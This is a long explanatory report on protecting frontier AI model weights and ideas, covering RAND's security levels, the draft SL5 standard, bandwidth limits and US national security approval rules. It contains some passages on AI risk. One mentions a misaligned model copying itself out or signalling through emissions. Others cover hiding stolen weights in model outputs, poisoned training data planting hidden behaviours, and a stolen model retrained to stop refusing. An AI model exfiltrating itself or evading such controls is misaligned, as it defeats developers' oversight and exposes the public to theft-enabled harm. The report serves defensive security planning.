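Secrecy does disadvantage everyone outside the talks. Other operators heard of the problem in December, months after the private discussions began, and they still have to rely on the companies' assurance that the threat is not immediate. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to complete their own switch to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now, with critical systems finishing earlier.

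## How strong must the protection be against the most capable states?

Security that stops criminals would probably not stop a foreign intelligence service that badly wanted a company's models. RAND's five-level scale is the usual way to express the difference. OpenAI and Anthropic appear to be at about the third level. A draft standard from the SL5 Task Force would require an isolated network, buildings without windows, and staff checks modelled on those for secret government work to reach the fifth.

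### RAND's five levels

RAND (2024) introduced the scale in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study of how to prevent the theft of frontier models, the most capable models of their time. The researchers sorted attackers into five classes by their resources and skill, and defined a security level to match each class. The short definitions in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) come to this:

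| Level | Attacks that a system at this level can probably stop |
| --- | --- |
| SL1 | Attempts by amateurs |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic attacks by professionals, with moderate effort or no particular target |
| SL3 | Attacks by cybercrime syndicates or insiders |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions, such as state hacking agencies |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable of those institutions |

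SL4 and SL5 can both describe protection against the same country. An agency that targets an AI company along with many others is running a standard operation, which SL4 is meant to stop. If the agency instead assigns its best people to that one company for years, SL4 is no longer enough. SL5 covers that kind of effort, but it is defined more cautiously than the other levels, as a system that only "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most such operations.

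RAND interviewed 32 experts for the study. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, six worked in government on national security, and the rest included security specialists from industry and experts on insider threats. From the interviews and published literature, the researchers compiled 38 attack vectors, which are distinct ways to obtain model weights. They included a vector if they found evidence that someone had used it successfully in the real world, or if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely. When the evidence was not public, they accepted the word of several experts that an attack had happened. This let them cover some advanced methods used by intelligence agencies, though readers cannot check those entries.

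The experts then scored how feasible each attack was for each class of attacker. RAND showed them draft scores, asked for corrections, held in-person workshops to debate the scores, and published rounded averages. Most experts commented on only a minority of the attacks, and RAND encouraged them to concentrate on scores they thought were wrong. Few objections to a score might therefore reflect either agreement or lack of attention. The scores are informed guesses, and the experts made them before AI models could carry out long attacks by themselves.

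The scale also covers only theft, copying and imitation of weights. RAND left sabotage and service interruptions for others to address, although states can cause both. A data centre could therefore protect its weights at SL5 and be no better at surviving a drone strike. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three AWS data centres in the Middle East, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*. The strikes cut power and set off fire-suppression systems, which caused further water damage.

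### Where do the companies stand?

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. Two people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below SL3 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, said the companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3".

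Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. This is a good reason to doubt the exact rating, because an outsider cannot see who has access to the weights or how closely anyone watches them. The objection is weaker against the main finding, because Anthropic itself said in its August risk report that sophisticated insiders, and state attackers who use new chains of unknown software flaws, were "out of scope" for its current safeguards. It added that no frontier developer met that standard and that it was investing heavily to reach it. The evidence about OpenAI is thinner, since it rests on the newspaper's sources and on Rosen. *Closing the AI Security Gap* also places frontier companies at roughly SL3.

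Many developers have published policies that tie stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve companies with such policies in 2025. Google DeepMind's policy uses RAND's scale. Its recommendations, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), include SL2 for a model that could greatly assist cyberattacks and SL4 for one that can automate machine-learning research.

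These recommendations are less strict than they appear. Google DeepMind wants security "generally aligned" with RAND's levels, but says it means RAND's goals and principles, not its specific benchmark measures. It also says that the whole frontier AI field has to adopt SL4 for automated research. A sensible argument for this condition is that if one company slows its work to protect its weights and a rival with a similar model does not, a foreign agency can steal the rival's weights. But the condition also lets every company delay until the others act.

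A 2026 intrusion at Anthropic is a more concrete example of the weak points. eSecurity Planet reported in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026) that Cathedral, a security startup, used AI agents to enter the company's business systems through third-party software. Cathedral said its agents needed less than 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no model weights, source code or conversations. It accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of its bug-bounty program, which invites outsiders to look for flaws. Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

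The intrusion is weak evidence about how well Anthropic guards its weights, because Cathedral never reached them. It does matter for other kinds of attack, such as bribery, because a spy who could read salary records and internal messages would have a good start in choosing which employee to approach.

### What happens when attackers use AI?

RAND classifies attackers by skill and resources, and AI is making skill cheaper to buy. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. The range, a practice network for attacks, imitates a company's network. The institute had hardened it and left no deliberate way in. Both models, made by OpenAI, compromised it without human help in every run they completed, and did original security research to do so. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168.

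The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded on the same range. No model had beaten the institute's small, weakly defended test network until Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did in April.

The test conditions favoured the attackers. Nobody was defending the network, a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, and the institute had switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work. A real company's security staff might notice the intruder and disconnect the machines it had taken over. The test also left out the physical and human parts of a state operation, such as recruiting an insider or tampering with a shipment of servers.

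Even so, the result suggests that RAND's feasibility scores are now too low for the weaker classes of attacker, at least for attacks over a network. A small criminal group may soon be able to attempt intrusions that used to require a large team. Nevo makes this point about less-resourced attackers in general in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. The test was run without safeguards, but that offers little reassurance, because a thief who stole a model's weights could run it without the developer's monitoring, retrain it to stop refusing, and use it to help with the next theft.

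Defenders can use the same models. A company that paid $168 to have its own network attacked every night could find and fix many flaws before attackers do. This helps most with flaws that engineers can fix quickly, and much less with a building that leaks radio signals or a chip that lacks a security feature.

### The SL5 standard

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort founded in March 2025, has focused on what companies cannot fix quickly. It is part of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published a preliminary version 0.1 of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* in March 2026.

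Current or former security chiefs from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google contributed to the standard, as did Rob Joyce, a former NSA cybersecurity director. The task force notes that contributors do not necessarily endorse everything in it.

The task force wants companies to be ready by 2028 or 2029 to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. It does not want them to operate at SL5 today. Version 0.1 therefore covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. It is a partial overlay on SP 800-53. A complete version would build on Impact Level 6 and CNSSI 1253, government requirements for classified systems.

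#### The attacker and the target

Thiergart and colleagues assume an operation as capable as about 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of anything public, working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. The attackers can also use infrastructure and access that their state has built up over decades. They may bribe or plant employees, tamper with hardware before delivery, break into buildings, or feed a model inputs designed to corrupt it.

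The isolated network is meant mainly for a company whose models are close to doing AI research by themselves. The design is based on the expectation that such a company will earn more from its models' internal research than from selling access to customers. This matters because a network without outside connections cannot run a public chatbot. If the company also sold access to the same model, it would need copies of the weights on machines connected to the internet, and a thief would go after those. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) describes a design for that second kind of site, with buildings that only run finished models and have strict partitions and data diodes, which let data pass in one direction only.

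#### Network and weight enclaves

The company would develop, train and run its protected models on an air-gapped network, which has no connection to any outside network. The network could link several sites, including an office in another city, as long as every site met the full requirements.

The weights would sit in weight enclaves, separate zones of the network for the machines that need direct access to them. Each enclave has to fit in a single facility. Only code that the company has tested and cryptographically signed may run there, and nobody may write and run code interactively. Experiments designed by AI models would run elsewhere on the network, in confined environments without access to the weights. An enclave's accelerators would also have to protect their memory from the servers they sit in, which current commercial chips do not fully do.

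Traffic between sites passes through two encryption devices in a row, made by different suppliers. If one supplier's device has a flaw or a hidden back door, the other still protects the data. But if both devices use the same encryption method, a mathematical weakness in that method could defeat both. The cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found in 2026 make this a practical concern.

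#### Buildings and radio signals

Thiergart and colleagues borrow building requirements from ICD 705, the US intelligence community's rules for rooms where people handle its most sensitive information. Machines and workstations on the protected network must be in "Red Zones", whose walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken enclosure. Windows are forbidden unless a safety code requires them. Staff enter through two interlocking doors that admit only authorised people, and may not bring wireless devices. Guards must respond to an alarm within 15 minutes, or within 5 if sensitive material is stored in the open.

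Electronics give off faint signals that spies can pick up, so the standard includes shielding for the whole Red Zone. It also includes filtering the power supply, because power lines can carry these signals too. Machines that process protected models also need shielded racks that reduce signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their power, over a wide range of frequencies. The shielding is also meant to block messages that an advanced model might send out by deliberately varying its machine's emissions.

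ICD 705 was written for rooms where people work with documents, not for data centres full of hot machines, so the task force is developing AI705, an overlay on those rules that covers work areas and emissions from AI data centres. Luis Cosio presented AI705 at the July workshop, according to NIST's agenda.

#### People and suppliers

Every job gets one of five sensitivity levels. All staff fill out a private version of the SF-86, the US government's long security clearance form, and those at the top two levels also go through interviews. At the third level, employees must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. At the fourth, they must also give notice of travel, and at the fifth, they accept restrictions on what they do after leaving the company. The company repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest.

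Only people at the fifth level may enter a Red Zone without an escort, so a visiting repair technician would have one throughout. At least two people at the fifth level must be there at all times. Sensitive operations on the weights need approval from two people, one of them at the fifth level.

The company scrutinizes its suppliers in a similar way. It keeps an inventory of them, passes its security requirements down to their subcontractors, and inspects critical parts with methods such as X-rays and electrical tests. It also tests a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery, for example by checking that they reject unsigned firmware.

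Thiergart and colleagues treat outside data as another part of the supply chain. New data stays in a physically separate staging area until software has screened it for poisoned documents and other malicious content, and people review what the software flags. They admit that the best available screening is not good enough against sophisticated attackers.

### How slowly must data leave?

Hardware also limits how fast data can leave each weight enclave. Even an intruder who controls all the software in the enclave could not exceed this limit. The limit is a useful last defence because it works even if nobody notices the intruder.

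Suppose a model has one trillion parameters, each stored in one byte, for a total of 8 trillion bits. Suppose also that the thief can use the whole outgoing link, does not compress the file, and goes unnoticed. The last column assumes that the enclave sends out ordinary text instead, at four bytes per token.

| Limit on outgoing data | Time to copy the weights | Text the link could carry |
| --- | --- | --- |
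| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 31 million tokens per second |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 3.1 million tokens per second |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 31,000 tokens per second |
| 100 kilobits per second | 2.5 years | 3,100 tokens per second |

At 1 megabit per second, a thief would need three months of steady copying, or longer if legitimate traffic used part of the link. By then the company might have found the intruder or replaced the model. Compressing the model to half a byte per parameter would cut the time to 46 days, if the model still worked well enough.

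The limit also restricts the company's own use of the model. If an AI agent writes 50 tokens per second, 31,000 tokens per second is enough for about 600 agents whose output leaves the enclave. A company that wants to automate research may need many more. Thiergart and colleagues suggest discarding the model's private reasoning before an answer leaves. If reasoning makes up 90% of the tokens, the same link could serve about 6,000 agents. Other options are to send only summarised results, or to have the protected model write a plan that less capable models outside the enclave carry out.

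A thief could hide a model's weights inside ordinary-looking answers, a few bits at a time. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* addresses this by checking that the model would really have produced the answers it appears to give. The goal is to make covert theft take days or years instead of minutes or hours, as part of a move from SL3 to SL4.

#### Training at more than one site

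The limit is much harder on companies that train one model at several sites. During training, the sites have to exchange corrections to the model, and a full set contains one correction for every parameter. At one byte each, that is another 8 trillion bits. A single exchange at 1 megabit per second would take 93 days, while ordinary training may need an exchange every few seconds.

Raising the limit to about 93 megabits per second would allow one full exchange per day, but it would also let a thief with access to the link copy the weights in a day. The company would instead have to make its corrections much smaller than the weights. If engineers could compress the corrections a hundredfold without spoiling the training, an exchange at 1 megabit per second would take about 22 hours.

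Thiergart and colleagues do not allow any direct network connection between enclaves. Larger transfers have to travel on encrypted drives. If a courier took 12 hours to carry a terabyte between two sites, the average speed would be about 185 megabits per second, far above the example limit. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that sites could train a model together by exchanging corrections by drive once a day. Otherwise, a company has to train the model at one site, which could limit the model's size if the company's largest training runs need the power of several sites.

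#### What limit does the standard set?

The standard sets no numerical limit. Each organisation chooses one that makes theft infeasible "within acceptable time scales", based on the size of its models and the attackers it expects. The specific thresholds are listed among the open questions.

Leaving the data-rate limit open is reasonable for a first draft, because a limit that suits a one-terabyte model would be too high for a much smaller one. But it leaves the same gap as NIST's data-centre draft, which also sets no figure. A later version could set a minimum time for a theft, such as one year, and let each company calculate its own limit. For the one-terabyte model, that limit would be about 250 kilobits per second.

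### Why are ideas harder to protect than weights?

The bandwidth limit works only if whatever needs protection is large. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that a company needs other controls if its models are not much larger than the outputs it has to send. A new training method might fit on one page of 5,000 characters, or 40,000 bits, which a link limited to 1 megabit per second can carry in 0.04 seconds.

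*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) extends RAND's earlier work to the protection of algorithmic insights, which are new techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Such insights are valuable. From 2012 to 2023, the computing power a language model needed to reach a fixed level of performance fell by half about every eight months. If that rate still held, a competitor two years behind would need eight times as much computing power for the same result. Stealing the insights could close that gap, and unlike stolen weights, the insights would also help with the competitor's next model.

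Weights are one file that few people need to read in full, whereas an insight can exist in code, documents, chat messages and the memory of everyone who worked on it. Someone can give it away in a conference talk, over dinner, or by leaving a screen visible. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 attack vectors, and the experts they consulted rated those that involve people and careless procedures as highly feasible even for the weakest class of attacker. A criminal who could never reach the enclave where the weights are kept might still learn something useful from an engineer who talks too freely.

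Controls on model weights would not stop someone from secretly recording a meeting. In an October 2026 case, police arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, as TechSpot reported in *OpenAI employee arrested* (2026). The engineer has pleaded not guilty, and OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights.

The main defence is compartmentalisation, which gives each person and machine only the knowledge needed for a given job. It protects against both spies and careless talk, because people can't reveal what they don't know. But it also prevents researchers from combining ideas from different projects, which is often how they make progress. At the two highest levels, a company might also have to restrict its researchers' travel and communication. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the conflict between security and productivity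 to be sharper here than for weights.

They therefore allow different security targets for weights and insights. A company could protect its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2 if it thought thieves were more likely to go after the weights. It should not neglect the weights in favour of the insights, because anyone with the weights can work out some of the techniques behind them.

### What remains unsettled in the SL5 draft?

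One of the main questions Thiergart and colleagues leave open is whether a private company can vet its staff well enough. A company cannot search intelligence files for a candidate's foreign contacts as a government can, and they say companies may need classified contracts or new laws to get the government's help. Privacy laws in California and Illinois may limit how closely a company can monitor staff. The draft also does not settle how to screen foreign citizens to an equal standard.

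They also ask whether anyone can reliably detect poisoned data, and whether a long-distance link can withstand an attack by a nation state, even with two encryption devices. If the link cannot, a company could not safely connect a research office in San Francisco to a data centre in another US state, which would make the design much less flexible.

Government agencies accredit rooms under ICD 705, but under the draft the company's own chief security officer would decide whether its building complies. That officer would be under pressure to approve a building the company had already spent a great deal of money on. The draft itself raises the question of whether self-certification provides meaningful assurance.

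The draft also lacks measures aimed specifically at a misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developer did not intend and might try to copy itself to outside computers. Many defences against spies would help, and the bandwidth limit works equally well whether a spy or the model is sending the data. Later versions are meant to cover the subject more directly.

#### The cost to research speed

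A researcher today might open a live coding session, look inside a model, change a line and try again a minute later. In a weight enclave, each change would have to be tested and signed first. This security measure would slow some safety research, particularly interpretability research, which studies a model's inner workings and needs direct access to the weights.

Thiergart and colleagues limit the slowdown to research by applying the strictest rules only to the enclaves and allowing quick experiments on the rest of the network. They do not estimate how much slower research would be overall. This omission matters because a company deciding whether to adopt the standard has to weigh the slowdown against the risk of theft, and a 5% slowdown would be much easier to accept than a 50% one.

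Companies have to make decisions about chips earliest, because designers must include security features before they send a chip for manufacture. A company that wants those features in 2029 has to persuade its supplier years before. According to the SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, companies on the current path will probably automate AI research before they reach SL5.

### Is SL3 a better target?

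RAND is also working on a standard for SL3, which Jair Aguirre presented at the July workshop. *Safety Security Framework*, a sample policy for AI developers, likewise sets SL3 as a minimum, with stronger protection for models that pose greater risks.

The best argument for SL3 is that companies can achieve it soon. The leading companies may not fully meet it yet, so reaching it would make them more secure. For algorithmic insights, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think level 3 probably fits within a recognisable company structure. It adds formal rules for classifying data, a programme against insider threats, separated networks and checks on suppliers. The two highest levels would change how the whole organisation works and might need government help.

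SL3 would also stop the attackers whose numbers are growing fastest. If cheap AI lets many more criminal groups attack AI companies, most attempts will come from groups that SL3 is meant to stop. But those groups may behave more like the states that SL4 covers as their tools improve, and a company that had just reached SL3 would fall behind again.

Spending the extra money on SL5 also wouldn't guarantee safety. As IAPS notes, foreign hackers frequently breach even high-security government systems. Those systems have had vetted staff and shielded rooms for decades. A company could build all the facilities in the draft and still lose its weights to an insider whom private screening missed.

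One argument for going further is that private firms do not bear all the harm a breach does to national security and so are likely to spend too little on preventing one, as IAPS points out. A company's judgement that SL3 is enough for its business is therefore weak evidence that it is enough for the public. According to Faisal, Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the *Financial Times* that the laboratories could do much more and should be required to. Nevo, one of the lead researchers on RAND's 2024 study, wants a national sprint to make SL5 available.

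How strong the protection must be depends on the model. SL3 is hard to justify for a model that can do most AI research by itself, because a state would make stealing it a top priority, and SL3 is by definition too weak to stop that. SL3 is a reasonable goal for models well behind the frontier, because a thief would gain little over what anyone can download.

A company does not have to choose one security level for all its systems. It could bring them all up to SL3 now while ordering the chips, reserving the land and starting the staff screening that SL5 would later require for a few models. If the most capable models turned out to be less dangerous than expected, the company would have wasted some money on shielding, but if it waited until the danger was obvious, it would need years to build the protection.

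## Which rules govern AI inside national security systems?

The SL5 draft is voluntary for private companies, but a government agency that wants to run AI on a secret network must follow rules from the Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS) and the director of the NSA. It also needs an official's written approval before it switches the system on. In June 2026 President Trump issued two memoranda that changed who makes these rules and ordered new ones for AI. The approval procedure is older than both memoranda and will affect an engineer's daily work more than either.

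### Where NIST's authority stops

Under the U.S. Code, minimum security standards based on NIST's work are "compulsory and binding" for ordinary federal systems. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, oversees how agencies secure these systems, with help from the Department of Homeland Security.

Title 44 of the U.S. Code exempts national security systems from most of these oversight powers. The defence secretary and the Director of National Intelligence hold OMB's main powers over certain military and intelligence systems. The code's *National security systems* provision makes each agency head responsible for protecting the systems the agency runs.

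NIST's standards therefore applied to these systems only if officials with authority over the systems approved the standards for use. CNSS did so for the most important ones. Its *Categorization and Control Selection for National Security Systems* (2022), better known as CNSSI 1253, adopts the SP 800-53 catalogue with changes. Where the two differ, CNSSI 1253 takes precedence.

The division is less sharp inside the Department of Defense (DoD), which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. DoD's *Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) notes that DoD organisations must take their controls from CNSSI 1253 for every system, whether or not it is a national security system. The army therefore uses the same document to choose controls for a model that drafts personnel letters and for one that analyses intercepted messages.

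Other rules apply to information regardless of which system holds it. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which oversees classification, gave agencies guidance on AI tools in *Responsible Use of CNSI and CUI with AI* (2026). An employee who pastes a secret report into a public chatbot breaks the classification rules, however secure the chatbot is.

### Who makes the rules after NSPM-12?

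President Trump rebuilt CNSS on 12 June 2026 through the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12*. He rescinded the 1990 directive that had given the committee its authority, along with President Biden's 2022 memorandum on national security systems. The new committee's four members are the chief information officers of DoD, the intelligence community and the federal government, and the NSA director's deputy for national security systems. A member of the National Security Council staff chairs it.

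Agencies must comply with the committee's directives and standards. If the committee reasonably suspects a threat, it can direct an agency to take any lawful action to protect a system, which could presumably include disconnecting it.

The NSA's director also serves as National Manager for these systems. In that role, the director advises the committee, sets minimum requirements for encryption, assesses how well agencies protect their systems, and runs a centre that evaluates and certifies security. If a threat is substantial, or if intelligence shows that an adversary can attack and intends to, the director can send an emergency directive straight to the head of an agency. The directive can cover systems that a contractor runs for the agency, such as a secret network in a cloud provider's building. A White House fact sheet quoted by MeriTalk describes the aim as using "the full technical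 power of the National Security Agency". However, the NSA may not examine an agency's system without telling the agency's chief information officer.

Each agency has to keep an inventory of its national security systems and update it every year. The agency need only report how many information systems it has and how many of them are national security systems, so it could comply without recording which ones run AI. The Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS) had until 11 August to set up a working group on which civilian agencies' systems qualify as national security systems, which suggests that the legal definition is hard to apply.

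By 10 October, CNSS was to ask cloud providers that host national security systems for secure configurations, the settings that agencies should use. The request does not cover providers' support for compartmented intelligence missions, which have the tightest limits on access. It makes sense for providers to propose the settings because they know their own products best, but they may favour settings that suit their business. CNSS has to decide independently whether to recommend the settings to the NSA's director.

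The rules for incident reporting will take longer. The White House gave the NSA's director 60 days to propose thresholds, CNSS another 60 to revise its policies, and agencies 60 more to update theirs. If each step takes the full 60 days, agencies will finish around 9 December.

### What changes between the civilian and classified sides?

The main legal change is that national security systems must now meet or exceed the protection in NIST's cybersecurity standards unless CNSS makes an exception or writes its own version. Previously, a NIST standard did not apply to these systems until someone with authority adopted it.

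This will change little at first, because CNSS had already adopted the SP 800-53 catalogue. It could matter more on subjects where CNSS has no rules of its own. But the memorandum refers to NIST's "standards", and most of NIST's AI work is guidelines and drafts. When NIST finishes its AI overlays, CNSS may have to decide whether they count as standards.

NIST also has no seat on the committee. The Commerce Secretary, whose department includes NIST, and the director of CISA can each only recommend an adviser. The NSA has a seat and supplies the committee's permanent staff. Its director may work with NIST, CISA, companies and universities on these systems but is not required to. The NSA joined the October incident practices, which shows that the agencies can cooperate without such a requirement.

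OMB now oversees how civilian agencies outside the intelligence community protect their national security systems, and the NSA can lend it staff for this work. For example, an NSA specialist could assess the Commerce Department's classified network on OMB's behalf.

CNSSI 1253 cites the 1990 directive, now rescinded, as the source of its authority. CNSS had until 10 September to review all its existing policies, and then another 90 days to rescind or revise them. Agencies presumably keep using the 2022 version of CNSSI 1253 until CNSS acts, but a contractor that designs a system around it should expect changes.

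### What did NSPM-11 order?

On 5 June, a week before NSPM-12, President Trump signed a memorandum on AI itself, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Much of it is about adopting AI quickly. Agencies are to give their national security staff access to frontier models "without delay", buy from several vendors, and adapt commercial or open-source models where possible. They may build their own if a commercial product does not suit the mission or is not secure enough. DoD had already agreed in May with eight AI companies to put their products on its classified networks, according to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026).

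The president also ordered officials to plan high-security AI computing facilities and a test range, set up exchanges for agencies to share data and models, and write baseline AI security practices for all national security agencies.

The most useful part for AI developers may be an offer of help. DoD, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA's AI centre were to form partnerships with willing companies to protect the most advanced models, including from malicious distillation. The government could share threat intelligence, run joint red-team exercises, and help to secure data centres and vet staff. Help with vetting would address a problem that the SL5 draft leaves open. Shared intelligence could also help against distillation. If an attacker spreads its questions over several developers' models, each developer might see nothing unusual, but an agency that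 hears from all of them could notice the pattern.

The Committee on National Security Systems and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) were to write a policy on how agencies govern AI in national security systems. The White House wanted the policy to match OMB's rules for other federal systems as far as appropriate.

#### Which deadlines have the agencies met?

The governance policy was due on 3 September, as were the plan for computing facilities, a classified annex and an update to DoD's directive on autonomous weapons. There is no public report that CNSS and OMB have issued the policy or that DoD has updated the directive. The update was still pending in late July, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

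The company partnerships, the baseline security practices and a set of standard test methods were due on 3 October. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the agencies met that deadline. White House officials review the practices and test methods before publication, so the agencies may have finished them on time without releasing anything. The classified annex could also exist without the public knowing. The NSA's September advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns fits the aim of the partnerships, but it does not show that the agencies have formed any.

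### Did the new memorandum remove safeguards?

NSPM-11 replaced President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security, known as NSM-25, and its guidance. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, criticised the change in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). The old framework prohibited certain uses of AI, identified high-impact uses that needed more scrutiny, and listed minimum practices for managing risk. EPIC found no comparable framework in NSPM-11. The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) also expressly required agencies to comply with human rights law and international humanitarian law.

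EPIC also objected to NSPM-11's wording, which refers to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", because the legal protections extend to noncitizens who count as US persons.

The administration argued that the earlier rules slowed agencies down with "undue bureaucracy", imposed "ideological mandates" and made the military dependent on single vendors. The White House also promised that national security agencies would never use AI to censor free speech or conduct unlawful surveillance of Americans. Commanders and agency heads are responsible for keeping that promise.

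*What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, by former officials Nguyen and Horowitz, is less critical of the text. Horowitz, who worked at the Pentagon, sees more continuity than change in the policy but questions whether anyone will trust this White House to carry it out. Nguyen, previously the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, points out that under President Biden, developers submitted frontier models to NIST for voluntary testing, while the new approach has the national security agencies build their own means of testing.

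EPIC is right that there is a gap. The old framework ended on 5 June, and its possible replacement was due three months later but has not appeared publicly. A promise to obey the law is weaker than a list of prohibited uses, because it leaves each agency to interpret the law for itself. CNSS and OMB could still restore some of the safeguards in their policy. The dispute is more about how agencies use AI than about how they protect it. An agency needs security approval for its system whichever president's memorandum is in force.

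### How does an agency approve an AI system for a secret network?

Suppose a military command wants a language model to summarise secret reports on a foreign country's air defences. The model comes from a commercial developer and will run in a cloud provider's facility. The command has to follow the Risk Management Framework, the government's standard procedure for approving systems. CNSSI 1253 covers the early steps, and DoD's guide explains what AI adds. The command can adapt the guide's advice, but it must still get the system approved.

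#### Categorisation

The command first considers how much harm a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would cause, and rates each as low, moderate or high. It might reach these ratings:

| Security goal | What could go wrong | Rating under CNSSI 1253 | Rating under NIST's method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confidentiality | The foreign country learns which radars the US has located | High | High |
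| Integrity | A false summary sends aircraft towards a missile battery | High | High |
| Availability | Analysts have to read the full reports for a day | Low | High |

NIST's method takes the highest of the three ratings and applies it to the whole system. CNSS keeps them separate, so the command in this example does not have to pay for backup servers it hardly needs.

AI makes the ratings less stable, because a model may combine facts from several secret reports into a summary that is more sensitive than any of them. DoD recommends that teams review the outputs at least at each reauthorisation and consider whether to change the system's category. The command might find that some of its summaries belong on a top-secret network.

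#### Selecting controls

The three ratings determine a baseline of controls. CNSS assumes that some insiders are hostile and that advanced attackers may already be inside the network, so it adds controls to NIST's baselines. The command then tailors these controls to its own system.

For this step, DoD provides tables that link known attacks on AI to suitable controls. The attacks come from ATLAS, a public database kept by the non-profit MITRE. The tables list controls separately for the model and the infrastructure under it. For example, physical access controls apply to the infrastructure, and records of origin apply to the model. Changes to either need approval from two people. A less familiar control for models is "tainting", or planting marked data so that the owner can recognise it if someone steals it.

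Both also need SC-4, the control on leftover data in shared hardware. DoD lists this control only by name, so a team would have to look in NIST's supercomputer overlay for advice on clearing data from accelerators.

The table for the development stage alone has about 200 entries. They include all 33 sub-items of one control on engineering principles. One of these, "Reduced Complexity", is difficult to apply to a model with a trillion parameters. The command can depart from the baseline if it documents the reasons in its security plan, and it must track any resulting risk until someone deals with it.

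#### Adding overlays

CNSS deliberately left classified information out of its baselines and publishes separate overlays for it, so the command adds the Classified Systems Overlay. Civilian agencies use this overlay too, and it appears in *Authorizing Official Program Guidance Documents*, a list the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps for officials who approve systems. If the reports name individuals, the command may also need a privacy overlay.

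DoD's AI guide is little help here. It covers AI systems at every classification level but does not discuss the differences between them, except to refer teams with the most sensitive intelligence to existing policies.

#### Hosting at Impact Level 6

DoD sorts cloud services by Impact Level, a different scale from the low, moderate and high ratings above. Level 2 is for public information and Level 4 for controlled unclassified information. Level 6 is for information classified up to Secret, so this command needs a Level 6 service. The provider has to keep it on separate equipment from its commercial cloud and staff it with people who hold security clearances.

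The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs many of DoD's networks, reviews cloud services and can give them a provisional authorisation. The command can rely on that review and concentrate on what it adds, including the model.

Impact Level 6 defines what information a cloud service may hold, while RAND's security levels (SLs) describe which attackers a system can probably stop. A Level 6 facility therefore does not automatically reach SL4 or SL5.

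#### Authorisation

An authorising official, who accepts the risk on the organisation's behalf, decides whether the system may operate. DoD requires this authorisation for the infrastructure, but the model instead goes through a lighter process called Assess Only. The team adds the results to the infrastructure's file, which should show who supplied the model, how it was trained, which software components it contains, and the findings from scans and tests.

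Under this arrangement, the command can usually add a new model to an approved system without a new authorisation. The official can still require one, and should if the risk has changed. This saves a lot of paperwork, but it treats a model much like any other software. The standard scans look for known software flaws, and DoD warns that vulnerabilities from poisoned training data may be hard to detect. A clean scan is therefore weak evidence that nobody has trained a hidden behaviour into the model.

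If the team finds a serious flaw that it cannot fix, the official can either refuse approval or justify the risk in writing and set out a plan to deal with it. DoD says there is no single answer to how much evidence is enough, so two officials could reach different decisions about the same model. DoD encourages organisations to share their evidence so others do not have to repeat the tests.

#### Monitoring and disposal

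After approval, the team has to review the controls at least once a year and scan the system whenever it adds a model. DoD also wants staff to watch for models that behave unexpectedly and for floods of junk input, which an attacker might use to influence a model's answers or make monitoring too expensive. If engineers change the infrastructure to fix a flaw, they should retest the model in case the change has affected it. An official may accept the risk of not monitoring a system but must document the reasons.

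When the command retires the system, it has to dispose of the weights, data and test results securely. In a cloud, it does this by destroying the encryption keys, which leaves the stored data unreadable as long as the encryption holds. Officials may be less comfortable with this method now that Anthropic and OpenAI have found weaknesses in some widely used cryptography.

### What is different from commercial use?

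A company can start using a commercial model over the internet in an afternoon. The developer runs the model, watches for misuse and replaces it when a better version is ready. On a secret network, the agency and its hosting provider have to do much of this themselves.

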